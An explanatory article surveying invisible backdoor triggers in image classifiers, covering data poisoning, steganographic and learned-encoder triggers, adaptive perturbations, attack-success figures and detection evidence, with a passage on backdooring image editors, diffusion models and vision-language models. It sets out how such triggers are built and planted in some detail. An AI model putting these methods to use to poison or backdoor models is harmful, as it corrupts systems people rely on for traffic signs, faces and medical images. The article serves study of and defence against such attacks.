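# Invisible backdoor triggers in image classifiers: how steganography and adaptive perturbations hide them, and why they often fail outside digital files

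## What is a backdoor attack, and what does it mean for a trigger to be invisible?

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model during training to plant a hidden behaviour, called the backdoor. When an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. It handles all other inputs normally, so tests on ordinary inputs do not expose the backdoor. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

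The first triggers were easy to see, such as a coloured sticker or a pair of glasses. An invisible trigger is one that a person does not notice when looking at the image, although software that analyses the pixel values may still detect it.

### One traffic sign, from training to misreading

In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018), Liao, Zhong and colleagues attacked a classifier for German traffic signs. It was trained on small colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign, each labelled with the correct class. During training, the model predicts a label for each photograph, and its weights are then adjusted to make the given label more probable.

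An attacker might want a model to read "No entry" signs as "Ahead only". The attacker adds the same faint pattern of pixel changes to some photographs of "No entry" signs, relabels them "Ahead only" and slips these poisoned samples into the training data. The owner then trains the model as usual. The model learns what the signs mean from most of the data, but it also learns from the poisoned samples to associate the faint pattern with "Ahead only". After training, it reads a plain "No entry" sign correctly, but if the attacker adds the pattern to a new photograph of that sign, the model answers "Ahead only", the target label.

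A little notation makes this exact, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the current standard. The trigger function $T$ takes an image $x$ and returns the triggered image $T(x)$. The target label is $t$. If the attacker has poisoned $n$ of the $N$ training samples, the poisoning rate is $n/N$, a share of the whole set. (Some papers quote a share of one class instead, which makes the number look much larger.) Two figures then describe the finished model $f$:

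- Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images for which $f(x)$ is the correct label.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images for which $f(T(x)) = t$.

Papers differ over which images count towards the second figure. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) leaves out images that already belong to the target class. This is sensible, because a model that classifies a triggered "Ahead only" sign as "Ahead only" is correct. Liao and colleagues counted only images from the one class under attack.

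In their 2018 experiments, poisoning 6,000 samples, or 2.8% of the training set, produced an average success rate of 90.6% over five pairs of signs and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that the amount of poison an attack needs depends heavily on the trigger. With 0.3% of the images poisoned in Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, a visible pasted patch succeeded 94.0% of the time, while BppAttack, which hides its trigger by rounding colours to fewer levels, succeeded 4.7% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 5%, both succeeded more than 98% of the time.

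Training on poisoned data amounts to minimising a sum of two losses, where a loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label. Training without a backdoor minimises only the first sum. Minimising the second trains the model to output $t$ whenever the trigger is present. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two terms to score the finished attack on images held back from training. Because $T(x)$ and $x$ are different inputs and a large network has the capacity to fit both, minimising one sum hardly interferes with minimising the other, so the model stays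 accurate on clean images.

### What the attacker controls

Some attackers only supply poisoned data and leave the training to the model's owner. The owner's training procedure then minimises both sums in the formula, because it does not distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones. Other attackers run the training themselves. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls these two cases data poisoning and outsourced training, and treats them as the main threat models, or sets of assumptions about what the attacker can do.

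In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a weak attacker of the first kind, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few samples, such as an insider on a data-collection team. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the second kind. Their victim pays another party to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it scores well enough on a private set of test images. The attacker may add samples, change the training settings or write the weights by hand.

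Control over training helps an attacker considerably. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight warping of the whole image as their trigger. Models trained on only clean images and images with this warp learned its pixel-level artefacts, and a known defence caught them. The researchers therefore added images with random other warps and correct labels, which forced the model to respond only to the secret warp. Because their threat model gives the attacker total control of training, their success rate is weak evidence of what a poisoned dataset on a public website could do to a model that someone else trains. Feng and colleagues study the harder case, in which the attacker can alter only a limited fraction of the data and has no control over the model's architecture or training procedure.

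Relabelling "No entry" photographs as "Ahead only" is called dirty-label poisoning. However well the trigger is hidden, anyone who compares a photograph with its label can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker instead alters photographs of actual "Ahead only" signs and keeps their correct labels, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong, as Nguyen and Tran note.

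The drawback is that the model can now learn to classify these images from the sign itself, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. Clean-label attackers often distort the images to make the sign harder to learn from. They can also use only images from the target class, so in a dataset of 100 equally sized classes, they can poison at most 1% of the whole set.

### The visible triggers of 2017

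The standard example comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained a detector of US traffic signs on images in which some stop signs had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. In a closely related model, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph says little about reliability, but it showed that this sort of trigger can work when photographed. The BadNets patch is also the one that still reached 94% in the 2026 measurements above.

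Chen and colleagues tried to make the trigger harder to see. Their Blended attack lays a second picture $k$ over the whole image like a watermark:

$$T(x) = \alpha\,k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how strongly the watermark shows. With a cartoon cat as $k$, the overlay was clearly visible at $\alpha = 0.2$, whereas a pattern of random noise at the same strength was hard to notice. The attacker can also use a lower $\alpha$ in the training images, which a reviewer might inspect, than in the test images. In a face-recognition system with around 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned samples carrying the noise at $\alpha = 0.2$ gave a 97.4% attack success rate when the test images carried it at $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 53.7% when the test images also carried it at 0.2.

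Liao et al. and Li et al. both said they did their later work because a person looking at the images could spot the existing triggers.

### An image as numbers

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Each value takes up eight binary digits, so it ranges from 0 to 255. A traffic-sign image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers. Changing the last binary digit of one number shifts it by one, say from 142 to 143, which no one can see. Steganography, the craft of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, uses such changes to store the message.

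The same image can also be described by its spatial frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness varies from place to place. In a photo of a clear evening sky above a gravel path, the sky is nearly all low frequency because it darkens slowly across the picture, while the gravel is high frequency because it flips between light and dark every few pixels. The discrete cosine transform splits any image into waves of different fineness and gives the strength of each.

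Most of the energy in an ordinary photograph is in low frequencies, the gradual changes in brightness and colour across the image. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary photographs with ones containing triggers and found excess high-frequency content with every trigger it examined. A pasted square adds high frequencies through its sharp edges, while a watermark adds them because the unrelated picture disrupts the smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels.

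### Scores for how much an image has changed

Researchers seldom ask people whether they can see a trigger. They usually compute a score from the original image and the triggered one. Two scores simply measure the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, restates the average squared change (MSE) in decibels, and *DSBA* (2026) gives the usual formula:

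$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

MAX is the highest possible pixel value, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change.

Very different changes to an image can have nearly the same L2 norm and PSNR. Raising all 3,072 values of the traffic sign by one step gives an L2 norm of about 55 and a PSNR of 48 decibels. Raising a single value by 55 steps gives almost the same scores. Only the L∞ norm differs clearly, at 1 in the first case and 55 in the second.

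SSIM (structural similarity) and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) are designed to match human vision more closely. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure block by block and averages the results. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained on photographs and measures the difference between the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS.

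The table gives results from Tajalli and colleagues for four triggers on Tiny-ImageNet, with pixel values rescaled to between 0 and 1 and a poisoning rate of 5%. The last column is a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the poisoned and clean samples fall into two clusters inside the trained model. A higher score means they are easier to tell apart.

| Trigger | L2 | L∞ | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Attack success | Separation inside the model |
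|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (pasted patch) | 4.99 | 0.73 | 26.5 | 0.96 | 0.042 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Blended (watermark) | 9.95 | 0.20 | 20.9 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 99.4% | 0.34 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 4.94 | 0.35 | 26.6 | 0.93 | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.34 |
| BppAttack (fewer colours) | 1.04 | 0.02 | 40.6 | 0.99 | 0.0009 | 98.4% | 0.43 |

The image-similarity metric PSNR gives nearly the same score to a patch that anyone can see and a warp designed to escape notice. Another metric, SSIM, rates the patched image as closer to the original than the warped one. Both scores are averaged over the whole image, so a small change barely affects them, even when it is obvious to a viewer. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that people notice differences once a third metric, LPIPS, exceeds 0.5, but it reports a value below 0.11 for the BadNets patch, so the rule would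 class a visible sticker as invisible.

BppAttack scores best on every visual measure, yet its poisoned samples separate most clearly from clean ones inside the model. On another dataset, CIFAR-10, its separation was 0.500, against 0.507 for the BadNets patch. A defender could not compute this number without already knowing which samples are poisoned, but it shows that there is evidence to find. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) likewise found no positive correlation between visual scores and a measure of stealth inside the model. However, it rated the BadNets patch as well hidden in the model, while the 2026 paper rated it as conspicuous.

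Software can sometimes detect a trigger without access to the model. In 2021 Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on images' spatial frequencies alone, without showing it any of the triggers it would later be tested on. On traffic signs, it flagged every image containing a trigger made invisible by limiting its L2 norm. The accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 12% of the clean images, which would be a nuisance in practice. The same researchers later built smoother triggers without the earlier ones' excess of high frequencies, so the result applies to the triggers of that period and not to every possible one.

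Making a trigger fainter can also make it less effective. *IU* (2026) reports a high success rate at a PSNR of 28 decibels and lower rates at 32 and 34, where the trigger is fainter.

### Two moments, and two ways in

After planting a backdoor, the attacker must still get the trigger into an image when the model is in use. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoors from poisoning that acts through training alone by this need for access to later inputs. The trigger therefore has to survive both stages. Before training, the owner may inspect, deduplicate, crop or compress the images. In use, the system may resize or compress its inputs again, perhaps with different settings. A trigger's visibility score can also differ between the two stages. For Adap-Blend, a later relative of the Blended attack, Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 26.4 decibels in the CIFAR-10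 training images and 20.9 in the test images.

The trigger used at test time must also resemble the training trigger in whatever respect the model has learned. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks with a fixed trigger can fail when its appearance or position at test time differs from training. The match need not be exact. In 2026, Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor with one trigger and activated it with others that were new to the victim model, but they had to choose triggers that a surrogate model represented much like the original.

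How an image reaches the model matters as much as when it does. An attacker who can submit a file can edit all 3,072 numbers in it. If the model gets its images from a camera, the attacker can change only the scene, and the numbers then depend on the lens, the light and the camera's processing. In 2017, Chen and colleagues doubted that anyone could alter a whole image in a real-world attack and turned to glasses that a person could wear. They still had to include real photographs of people wearing the glasses among the poisoned samples, because edited images alone did not work through a camera. A pattern that shifts each pixel by a step or two is much easier to lose than a visible pair of glasses, since two photographs of the same sign taken a second apart can differ by more than that.

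## How does steganography hide a trigger in an image?

The simplest way to hide a trigger in an image file is to write text into the least significant bits (LSBs), the last binary digits of the pixel values. Li and colleagues used this old steganographic method to hide a backdoor trigger in 2019.

### Writing text into the last digits

The pixel value 138 is 10001010 in binary. To store a 1 in the last digit, the attacker changes the final 0 to 1, giving 10001011, or 139. To store a 0, the attacker leaves the value alone, since it already ends in 0. Anyone who knows the order of the pixels can recover the text from their last digits. (The 2019 paper misprints the binary form of 138 as 10000110, which is 134.)

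The trigger in the main experiments was the word "Apple" written 100 times, which is 500 characters of eight bits each, or 4,000 bits. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 lowest binary digits. The remaining 928 bits go into the second-lowest digits, starting again from the first pixel, where each changed digit moves the colour value by two steps. Li and colleagues used at most the four lowest digits, because changes of more than 15 steps start to show. Using all four, an image of this size can hold 1,536 characters.

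About half the digits already match the text by chance, so they don't change. If the image's low digits are close to random, the 500-character text gives a PSNR of about 48 decibels, compared with the 26.5 decibels that Tajalli and colleagues measured for the BadNets patch.

### Why a longer text is easier to learn and easier to see

A neural network receives pixel values as numbers rather than binary digits, and 138 and 139 are nearly equal, so it is not obvious how the network could detect the hidden text. Li and colleagues pointed out that neural networks had already learned to detect LSB messages, and reasoned that a classifier could do the same.

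Embedding a 1 from the text either leaves a pixel value unchanged or raises it by one, so over many images the value at that position rises by 0.5 on average. Embedding a 0 lowers the value by the same average amount. Because the text occupies the same positions in every poisoned image, the shifts at each position are always in the same direction, and a network that adds up thousands of them can separate poisoned images from clean ones.

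The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, to measure how the length of the hidden text affects retraining time. They started with a classifier trained on clean data. They hid text in 5% of one class's training images (0.5% of the whole set), changed those images' labels to the target label, and retrained the classifier on them together with the clean data. Retraining took 300 epochs, or passes through the data, with a 200-character text and 11 epochs with a 600-character text.

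The shorter text is 1,600 bits long and is stored in about half of the pixel values. The longer text is 4,800 bits long, so it fills the lowest bit of every pixel value and the second-lowest bit of 1,728 of them. Writing to the second-lowest bit shifts that bit's contribution by one whole step on average. Across the whole image, the longer text produces about four times as much consistent shift that the network can detect.

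The same extra changes make a longer text easier to see. PASS, a version of the SSIM similarity score that first aligns the two images, fell as the text grew. The effect is small at these lengths because even 600 characters move no pixel value by more than three steps. It grows quickly once the text reaches the third and fourth lowest binary digits, where changing one digit moves the value by four or eight.

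### Traffic signs, photographs and handwritten digits

The most informative test used GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset that Liao and colleagues had used in their attack. Li and colleagues tried three pairs of sign types and trained a control model for each pair, changing the labels of the selected images but hiding nothing in them.

| Source sign → target label | Attack success with hidden text | Attack success with changed labels only | Clean accuracy with hidden text |
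|---|---|---|---|
| Stop → speed limit | 92.6% | 0% | 96.8% |
| Warning → stop | 98.9% | 2.1% | 97.3% |
| Speed limit → warning | 96.4% | 0% | 96.8% |

The hidden text accounts for nearly all of the success on these three pairs, because the control shows that wrong labels alone did not teach the model to confuse the two signs.

The attack needed a much higher poisoning rate on traffic signs than on general photographs. It reached 95.1% success on GTSRB with 22% of the source class poisoned, and 96.6% on CIFAR-10 with 4%. These rates are shares of a single class, not of the whole training set. The attacker also ran the retraining, which makes the attack easier.

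Results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were less consistent. Over the 90 possible pairs of source and target digit, the lowest success rate was 68.2%, for 2s that the attacker wanted read as 6s. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.5% to 96.2% in the worst case. The researchers suggested that some classes lie further apart inside the model and that a longer text could overcome this. It is unclear how the text fitted into the images. A standard MNIST image has 784 grey values, so 4,000 bits would take up more than five bits of each value, above the limit of four, unless the researchers enlarged the images first.

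On one MNIST pair, with 10% of the source class poisoned, the model learned a visible four-pixel pattern in 5 epochs but needed 20 to learn the hidden text. A single altered pixel was the hardest to learn, taking 80 epochs even with half of the class poisoned. All three attacks eventually reached success rates above 98%.

The hidden text scored much better on similarity than the four-pixel pattern. On traffic signs, the text scored 0.9997 on PASS and 0.00012 on LPIPS, while the pattern scored 0.9695 and 0.0214. The text's scores on CIFAR-10 were almost the same, at 0.9997 and 0.00014. These scores are credible because hiding the text changes pixel values by at most three steps.

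*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) returned to LSB embedding with a design that needs no learning. It hides a message together with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. A program separate from the classifier reads the low digits. If the signature is valid, the program replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong one. Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

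The network is unchanged, so it keeps its clean accuracy, and nobody without the key can make a working trigger. However, the attacker has to supply the whole system, and the extra program is hidden only from people who can query the model but not inspect it. The trigger is also brittle, since one wrong bit in the message or signature makes the check fail.

### How a network learns to hide a message

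LSB steganography stores text in the same digits of the pixel values whether the picture shows clear sky or gravel. This leaves statistical traces that software can find, and almost any processing that changes those values will scramble the text. In learned steganography, a neural network determines where to put the message and how strongly to alter each part of the picture.

The design that most of the later triggers borrow is *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), which hides web links in photographs so that a phone can read them from a print or a screen. It stores 100 bits per picture and trains two main networks together:

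1. The encoder receives a picture and a random string of bits, and returns a slightly altered picture.
2. The decoder receives only the altered picture and has to output the string. At first it can only guess.
3. The training procedure compares the decoder's output with the true string and adjusts both networks, so that the encoder writes more legibly and the decoder reads more accurately.

After many thousands of rounds, the two networks share a code that nobody designed. If training rewarded only correct reading, though, the encoder would scrawl the message across the picture. The loss therefore also penalises visible change:

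$$L = \lambda_M L_M + \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_P L_P + \lambda_C L_C$$

The message loss $L_M$ grows as the decoder gets more bits wrong. $L_R$ measures the squared size of the pixel changes, and $L_P$ is the LPIPS distance between the original and the altered picture. $L_C$ comes from a third network, the critic, which learns to tell altered pictures from untouched ones. The more easily it can do so, the higher the encoder's loss. Raising the message weight $\lambda_M$ makes the message easier to recover and the changes easier to see, and raising the other weights does the opposite.

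StegaStamp begins training with its three penalties for altering the image set to zero. If they applied from the start, the encoder could reduce its loss most easily by leaving the image unchanged, and the decoder would have nothing to learn from. Once the decoder can read the encoder's crude early marks, the penalties increase and the marks become fainter.

The training procedure also distorts each altered picture before the decoder sees it, imitating the damage from printing and photography, so the encoder must write each bit robustly enough for the decoder to recover it from a damaged copy. With 100 bits and hundreds of thousands of pixel values, the encoder has plenty of room to repeat each bit, whereas the LSB experiments put 4,000 bits into 3,072 values and left no room for repetition. Even if the decoder can read a printed picture through a camera, a backdoored classifier may not react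 to it.

### From hidden message to trigger

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one that ran the LSB experiments, built a backdoor on this design in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. Later papers usually call their attack ISSBA. The attacker supplies only training data and knows nothing about the victim's model.

The attacker first trains an encoder and a decoder with StegaStamp's architecture. The decoder is used only during this training. The attacker then uses the encoder to hide one fixed string, such as the name of the target label, in some of the training images, and gives those images the target label. When the victim trains a classifier on the data in the usual way, it learns to associate the encoder's changes with the target label. To activate the backdoor, the attacker passes a new image through the same encoder with the same string.

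The encoder computes the pixel changes from both the string and the picture, so the same string produces different changes in different images. The penalties on visible change encourage this. A ripple that would stand out against clear sky disappears in gravel, so an encoder that adapts to the picture achieves a lower loss than one that adds the same pattern everywhere. ISSBA's trigger is therefore sample-specific. It was designed this way because most defences of the time looked for a single pattern common to all poisoned images.

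They tested it on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on 100 people from the face collection MS-Celeb-1M. With 10% of the whole training set poisoned, the results in 2021 were:

| Dataset | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | PSNR (dB) | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 99.5% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 27.2 | 83 |
| MS-Celeb-1M subset | 100% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 28.7 | 91 |

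Poisoning 2% of the training images still gave attack success rates above 95% on both ImageNet and the face dataset. An encoder trained on one dataset also worked on the other, with success rates of 99.4% and 99.5%. An attacker can therefore reuse an encoder instead of training a new one, which took about seven and a half hours for ImageNet and under four for the faces. Hiding a trigger generally requires such preparation, and *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) likewise describes invisible attacks as generally more complex to deploy than visible ones.

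The poisoning would be easier to notice from the number of images in each class than from the pixel changes. The ImageNet subset had 500 training images per class. Poisoning 10% of the set gives about 10,000 images the same label, making the target class roughly twenty times as large as any other. Poisoning 2% makes it about five times as large.

The changes are not small by the usual measures either. The poisoned images have a PSNR of 27 decibels, close to that of a pasted patch and far below the 48 decibels calculated for the LSB text. Judging by eye, the researchers found that these images looked natural, whereas a faint watermark that scored 45.8 decibels was still obvious on dark backgrounds.

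### What the classifier picks up

According to Li and colleagues, the classifier learns to link the hidden string to the target label. Their own follow-up tests do not rule out that it instead learns to recognise traces the encoder leaves in any picture, whatever the string.

In one test, the researchers added the pixel changes computed for one image to a different image. This should have failed if each trigger worked only on its own image. Success dropped to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on the faces. Changes computed for one person's face worked on almost anyone's, so the trigger behaved much like a fixed pattern. The researchers suspected this was because faces resemble one another, and they had also aligned and cropped them all in the same way.

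In another test, the researchers ran images of random noise through the encoder. The resulting images activated the backdoor at least 99.9% of the time in both models, even though they contained no object or face. The classifiers were evidently reacting to something the encoder adds, largely regardless of the original image.

More recent work on steganography fits this explanation. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) examines networks that hide one picture inside another. A decoder trained to recover pictures hidden by its own encoder could also recover pictures hidden by other models, because the models leave similar embedding patterns. Such patterns may help explain how a classifier can learn from changes that never repeat pixel for pixel. This evidence is indirect because the experiments did not involve backdoors. A direct test would hide a different string with the same encoder and check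 whether the backdoor still responds.

### Triggers without a string

*Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, a preprint by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), describes a successor to ISSBA that does not use the string. The attacker first puts an obvious mark on the image, such as dark red lines along the edges of every object. The attacker then passes the image through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove such marks and rebuild the original picture. The rebuilt picture looks clean but keeps a faint residue, which serves as the trigger. The residue differs between images because their edges lie in different places.

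With 10% of the whole set poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on subsets of the same two collections. With 1% poisoned, it succeeded 94% to 95% of the time on ImageNet and more than 99% on faces. The autoencoder took less than three minutes to train. When the researchers swapped triggers between images, success fell to 0.24% or less on ImageNet and 1.52% or less on faces, the biggest difference from ISSBA. The two papers used different image sizes and selections of classes, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap between ISSBA's 98.1% and 1.52% here is too wide for those differences alone to explain.

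The swap test adds the residue from one picture to another image. Because the residue is the difference between a rebuilt picture and its original, it contains outlines of that picture. These add faint edges in the wrong places, which may change the classifier's output regardless of any secret pattern. An autoencoder also tends to soften any picture it rebuilds, and the classifier may have learned to recognise that softness instead of the vanished red lines.

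The trigger is also no harder to see than ISSBA's. Its PSNR was about 25 decibels on ImageNet and 26 on faces, and its SSIM on ImageNet was 0.73 to 0.74, worse than a blended watermark's 0.84. The published version, by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *IsBad*, again reports 99.8% success and adds tests against two newer defences.

Another approach lets the victim's own model do the decoder's job. Chen (2024), in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, passed a clean image through a trained copy of the victim model and took its high-level features, the values in the last feature layer that describe what the picture shows. He strengthened the features that the model weighted most and weakened the rest. An encoder then learned to produce a picture that looks like the original but yields the altered features. Its loss has only two terms:

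$$L = \lambda_1\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\,\lVert t - \hat{t}\,\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are the clean and poisoned pictures, $t$ is the altered features, and $\hat{t}$ is the features the model extracts from the poisoned picture. The first term keeps the poisoned picture looking like the clean one, and the second embeds the trigger. With 10% of the whole set poisoned, the success rates in 2024 were 99.8% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, at a PSNR of 32 to 35 decibels. These similarity scores are better than ISSBA's, but the attacker needs to know the victim model's architecture, which ISSBA does not require.

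### Models from phone apps

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had trained for the purpose, but Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, attacked models already shipped in apps. They searched 38,387 apps, extracted 89 models and selected 11 image classifiers whose purpose and labels they could identify, including classifiers for traffic signs, banknotes and retinal diseases. They did not have the original training data, so they collected pictures to match the labels, hid a string in some of them with a StegaStamp-style encoder and retrained the models.

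The backdoored models gave the target label for 96.4% of triggered images on average, ranging from 86.4% to 100%. Adding the backdoor left average accuracy on clean images unchanged at 91.2%. On the same models, the average success rate was 95.3% with a plain white square as the trigger and 95.6% with a fixed pattern of faint random noise, so the learned trigger added about one percentage point at most. Its main advantage was that it changed the image's appearance less. On ImageNet pictures, its PSNR, which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original, was 26.4 decibels, against 15.0 for the square and 20.9 for the noise.

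The attack shows that models in real apps can learn such a trigger, but planting one may still be hard for an outsider, who would have to replace the model inside the victim's app.

### When the hidden message chooses the output

In ISSBA, the hidden string only activates the backdoor. Its content doesn't affect the result, because the backdoor always produces the same target label. Later attacks on generative models use the hidden content as an instruction.

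The password approach does work on these models. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) uses three existing watermarking networks, including StegaStamp, to poison a model that edits pictures according to written requests. Because these networks already exist, the attacker does not have to train an encoder. The poisoned model edits clean pictures as requested, but when given a watermarked one, it produces a picture the attacker chose in advance.

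*Parasite* (2025) attacks a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise in stages. The attacker hides the desired output picture inside an ordinary one by changing the strengths of the waves that the discrete cosine transform splits the ordinary picture into. During training, the model learns to output whatever picture is hidden in its input. The attacker can therefore choose a new output after training by hiding a different picture, without poisoning the model again.

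*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in text. The attacker starts with a visible trigger, a small reference picture pasted into the corner of the image, which stands for the answer the attacker wants. To hide it, the attacker computes faint noise, limited in its L∞ norm, that produces the same features in the model as the pasted picture would. The noise contains no string or recognisable picture, only what triggers the model's response, so the attacker has to use a model to calculate it.

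## How are small perturbations fitted to a model so that it learns them as a trigger?

With steganography, the attacker chooses a message and the classifier has to learn to detect it. An attacker can also start from a classifier, compute which small pixel changes already push images towards the target label, and use those changes as the trigger. Liao and colleagues tried this in 2018 and compared it with a pattern they had chosen without using a model.

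### A regular pattern and a computed one

A static perturbation is a pattern chosen without using a model. The attacker divides the image into small square blocks and brightens the pixel at the same position in each block by the same amount. With two-by-two-pixel blocks and an increase of 10 brightness steps, a quarter of the pixels become slightly brighter. A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier, slides small filters across the image, so Liao and colleagues expected it to pick up a repeated dot easily.

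This pattern is unrelated to the features that distinguish one traffic sign from another. To make an adaptive perturbation, the attacker takes a trained classifier and some images from the class under attack, such as "No entry", and computes a single pattern that moves all of them closer to being classified as "Ahead only". The calculation extends two earlier methods for fooling unmodified models. DeepFool (2016) looks for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify a particular image. Universal adversarial perturbations (2017) are single patterns that make a model misclassify most images.

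### The smallest step towards the target label

A classifier computes a score for every class and answers with the highest. Let $s_c(x)$ be the score of the image's correct class and $s_t(x)$ the score of the target label. The gradient of a score, written $\nabla$, lists how much the score rises when each pixel value rises by one. The difference between the two gradients, $w = \nabla s_t(x) - \nabla s_c(x)$, therefore shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken in order to favour the target label. If the scores change at a steady rate around $x$, the smallest change that makes them equal is:

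$$r = \frac{s_c(x) - s_t(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\; w$$

The numerator is the gap to close, and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $w$. Moving along $w$ closes the gap fastest, and any sideways movement would enlarge the change without closing more of it. (The pseudocode in the 2018 paper omits the final $w$, which would reduce the whole pattern to a single number.)

A picture with only two pixels shows how this works. Suppose a classifier computes these scores:

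$$s_c = 4x_1 + x_2 \qquad\qquad s_t = x_1 + 5x_2$$

For the image (60, 20), the scores are 260 and 160, so the correct class leads by 100. The gradients are (4, 1) and (1, 5), so $w$ is (−3, 4), with a squared length of 25. The step is (100/25)$w$ = 4$w$ = (−12, 16). This step darkens the first pixel to 48 and brightens the second to 36, and both scores become 228. Any larger step in that direction makes the classifier choose the target label.

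In a real network, the gradients change as the image changes, so the formula is only an approximation. The algorithm therefore takes a step, recalculates the gradients at the new point, and repeats.

### One pattern for many images

The attacker wants one pattern that works on every "No entry" sign, so a step computed for a single photograph is of little use as a trigger. The algorithm therefore goes through the images one at a time and adds the current shared pattern to each. If the model already assigns the target label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it computes the extra step that this image needs, adds it to the shared pattern, and clips the result so that no pixel changes by more than the permitted maximum. It repeats the pass through all the images up to a set number of times.

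In the two-pixel example, limiting the change to 10 steps per pixel reduces (−12, 16) to (−10, 10). The image becomes (50, 30), with scores of 230 and 200. The model still gives the correct label, but that label's lead has shrunk from 100 to 30. A static pattern that brightened the first pixel by 10 would have increased the lead to 130.

Liao and colleagues found something similar with real traffic signs. When they added an adaptive pattern with a maximum change of 10 to the signs and showed them to a model without a backdoor, the model gave the target label only 1.6% of the time. The rate rose to 28.4% at a maximum change of 20, 74.7% at 30 and 90.8% at 40. A faint adaptive pattern therefore depends mainly on poisoned training data, but a strong one usually works without a backdoor. This means a high attack success rate for this type of trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the researchers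 also test the trigger on a clean model.

### The traffic-sign tests of 2018

The main tests covered five pairs of German traffic signs. Some pairs looked alike, such as "Keep right" and "Keep left", and others did not, such as "Yield" and "Dangerous curve to the right". Liao and colleagues computed the adaptive patterns on a surrogate model with a different architecture from the victim's. They relabelled the poisoned samples (dirty-label poisoning), and the victim then trained from scratch on a mixture of clean and poisoned samples. Both patterns had a maximum change of 10.

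The attacker had access to the training data in one setting, but only to a separate pool of 23,520 images in the other, and had to use that pool both to train the surrogate and to make the poisoned samples. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the five pairs. The 10,000 poisoned samples make up 4% to 5% of the whole training set, and the 4,000 make up just under 2%.

| Pattern | Attacker's images | Success with 10,000 poisoned samples | Success with 4,000 |
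|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Training data | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| Adaptive | Separate pool | 91.6% | 88.1% |
| Static | Training data | 88.2% | 72.1% |
| Static | Separate pool | 50.9% | 22.0% |

The adaptive pattern reduced clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point in all these tests, and the static pattern reduced it by up to one point.

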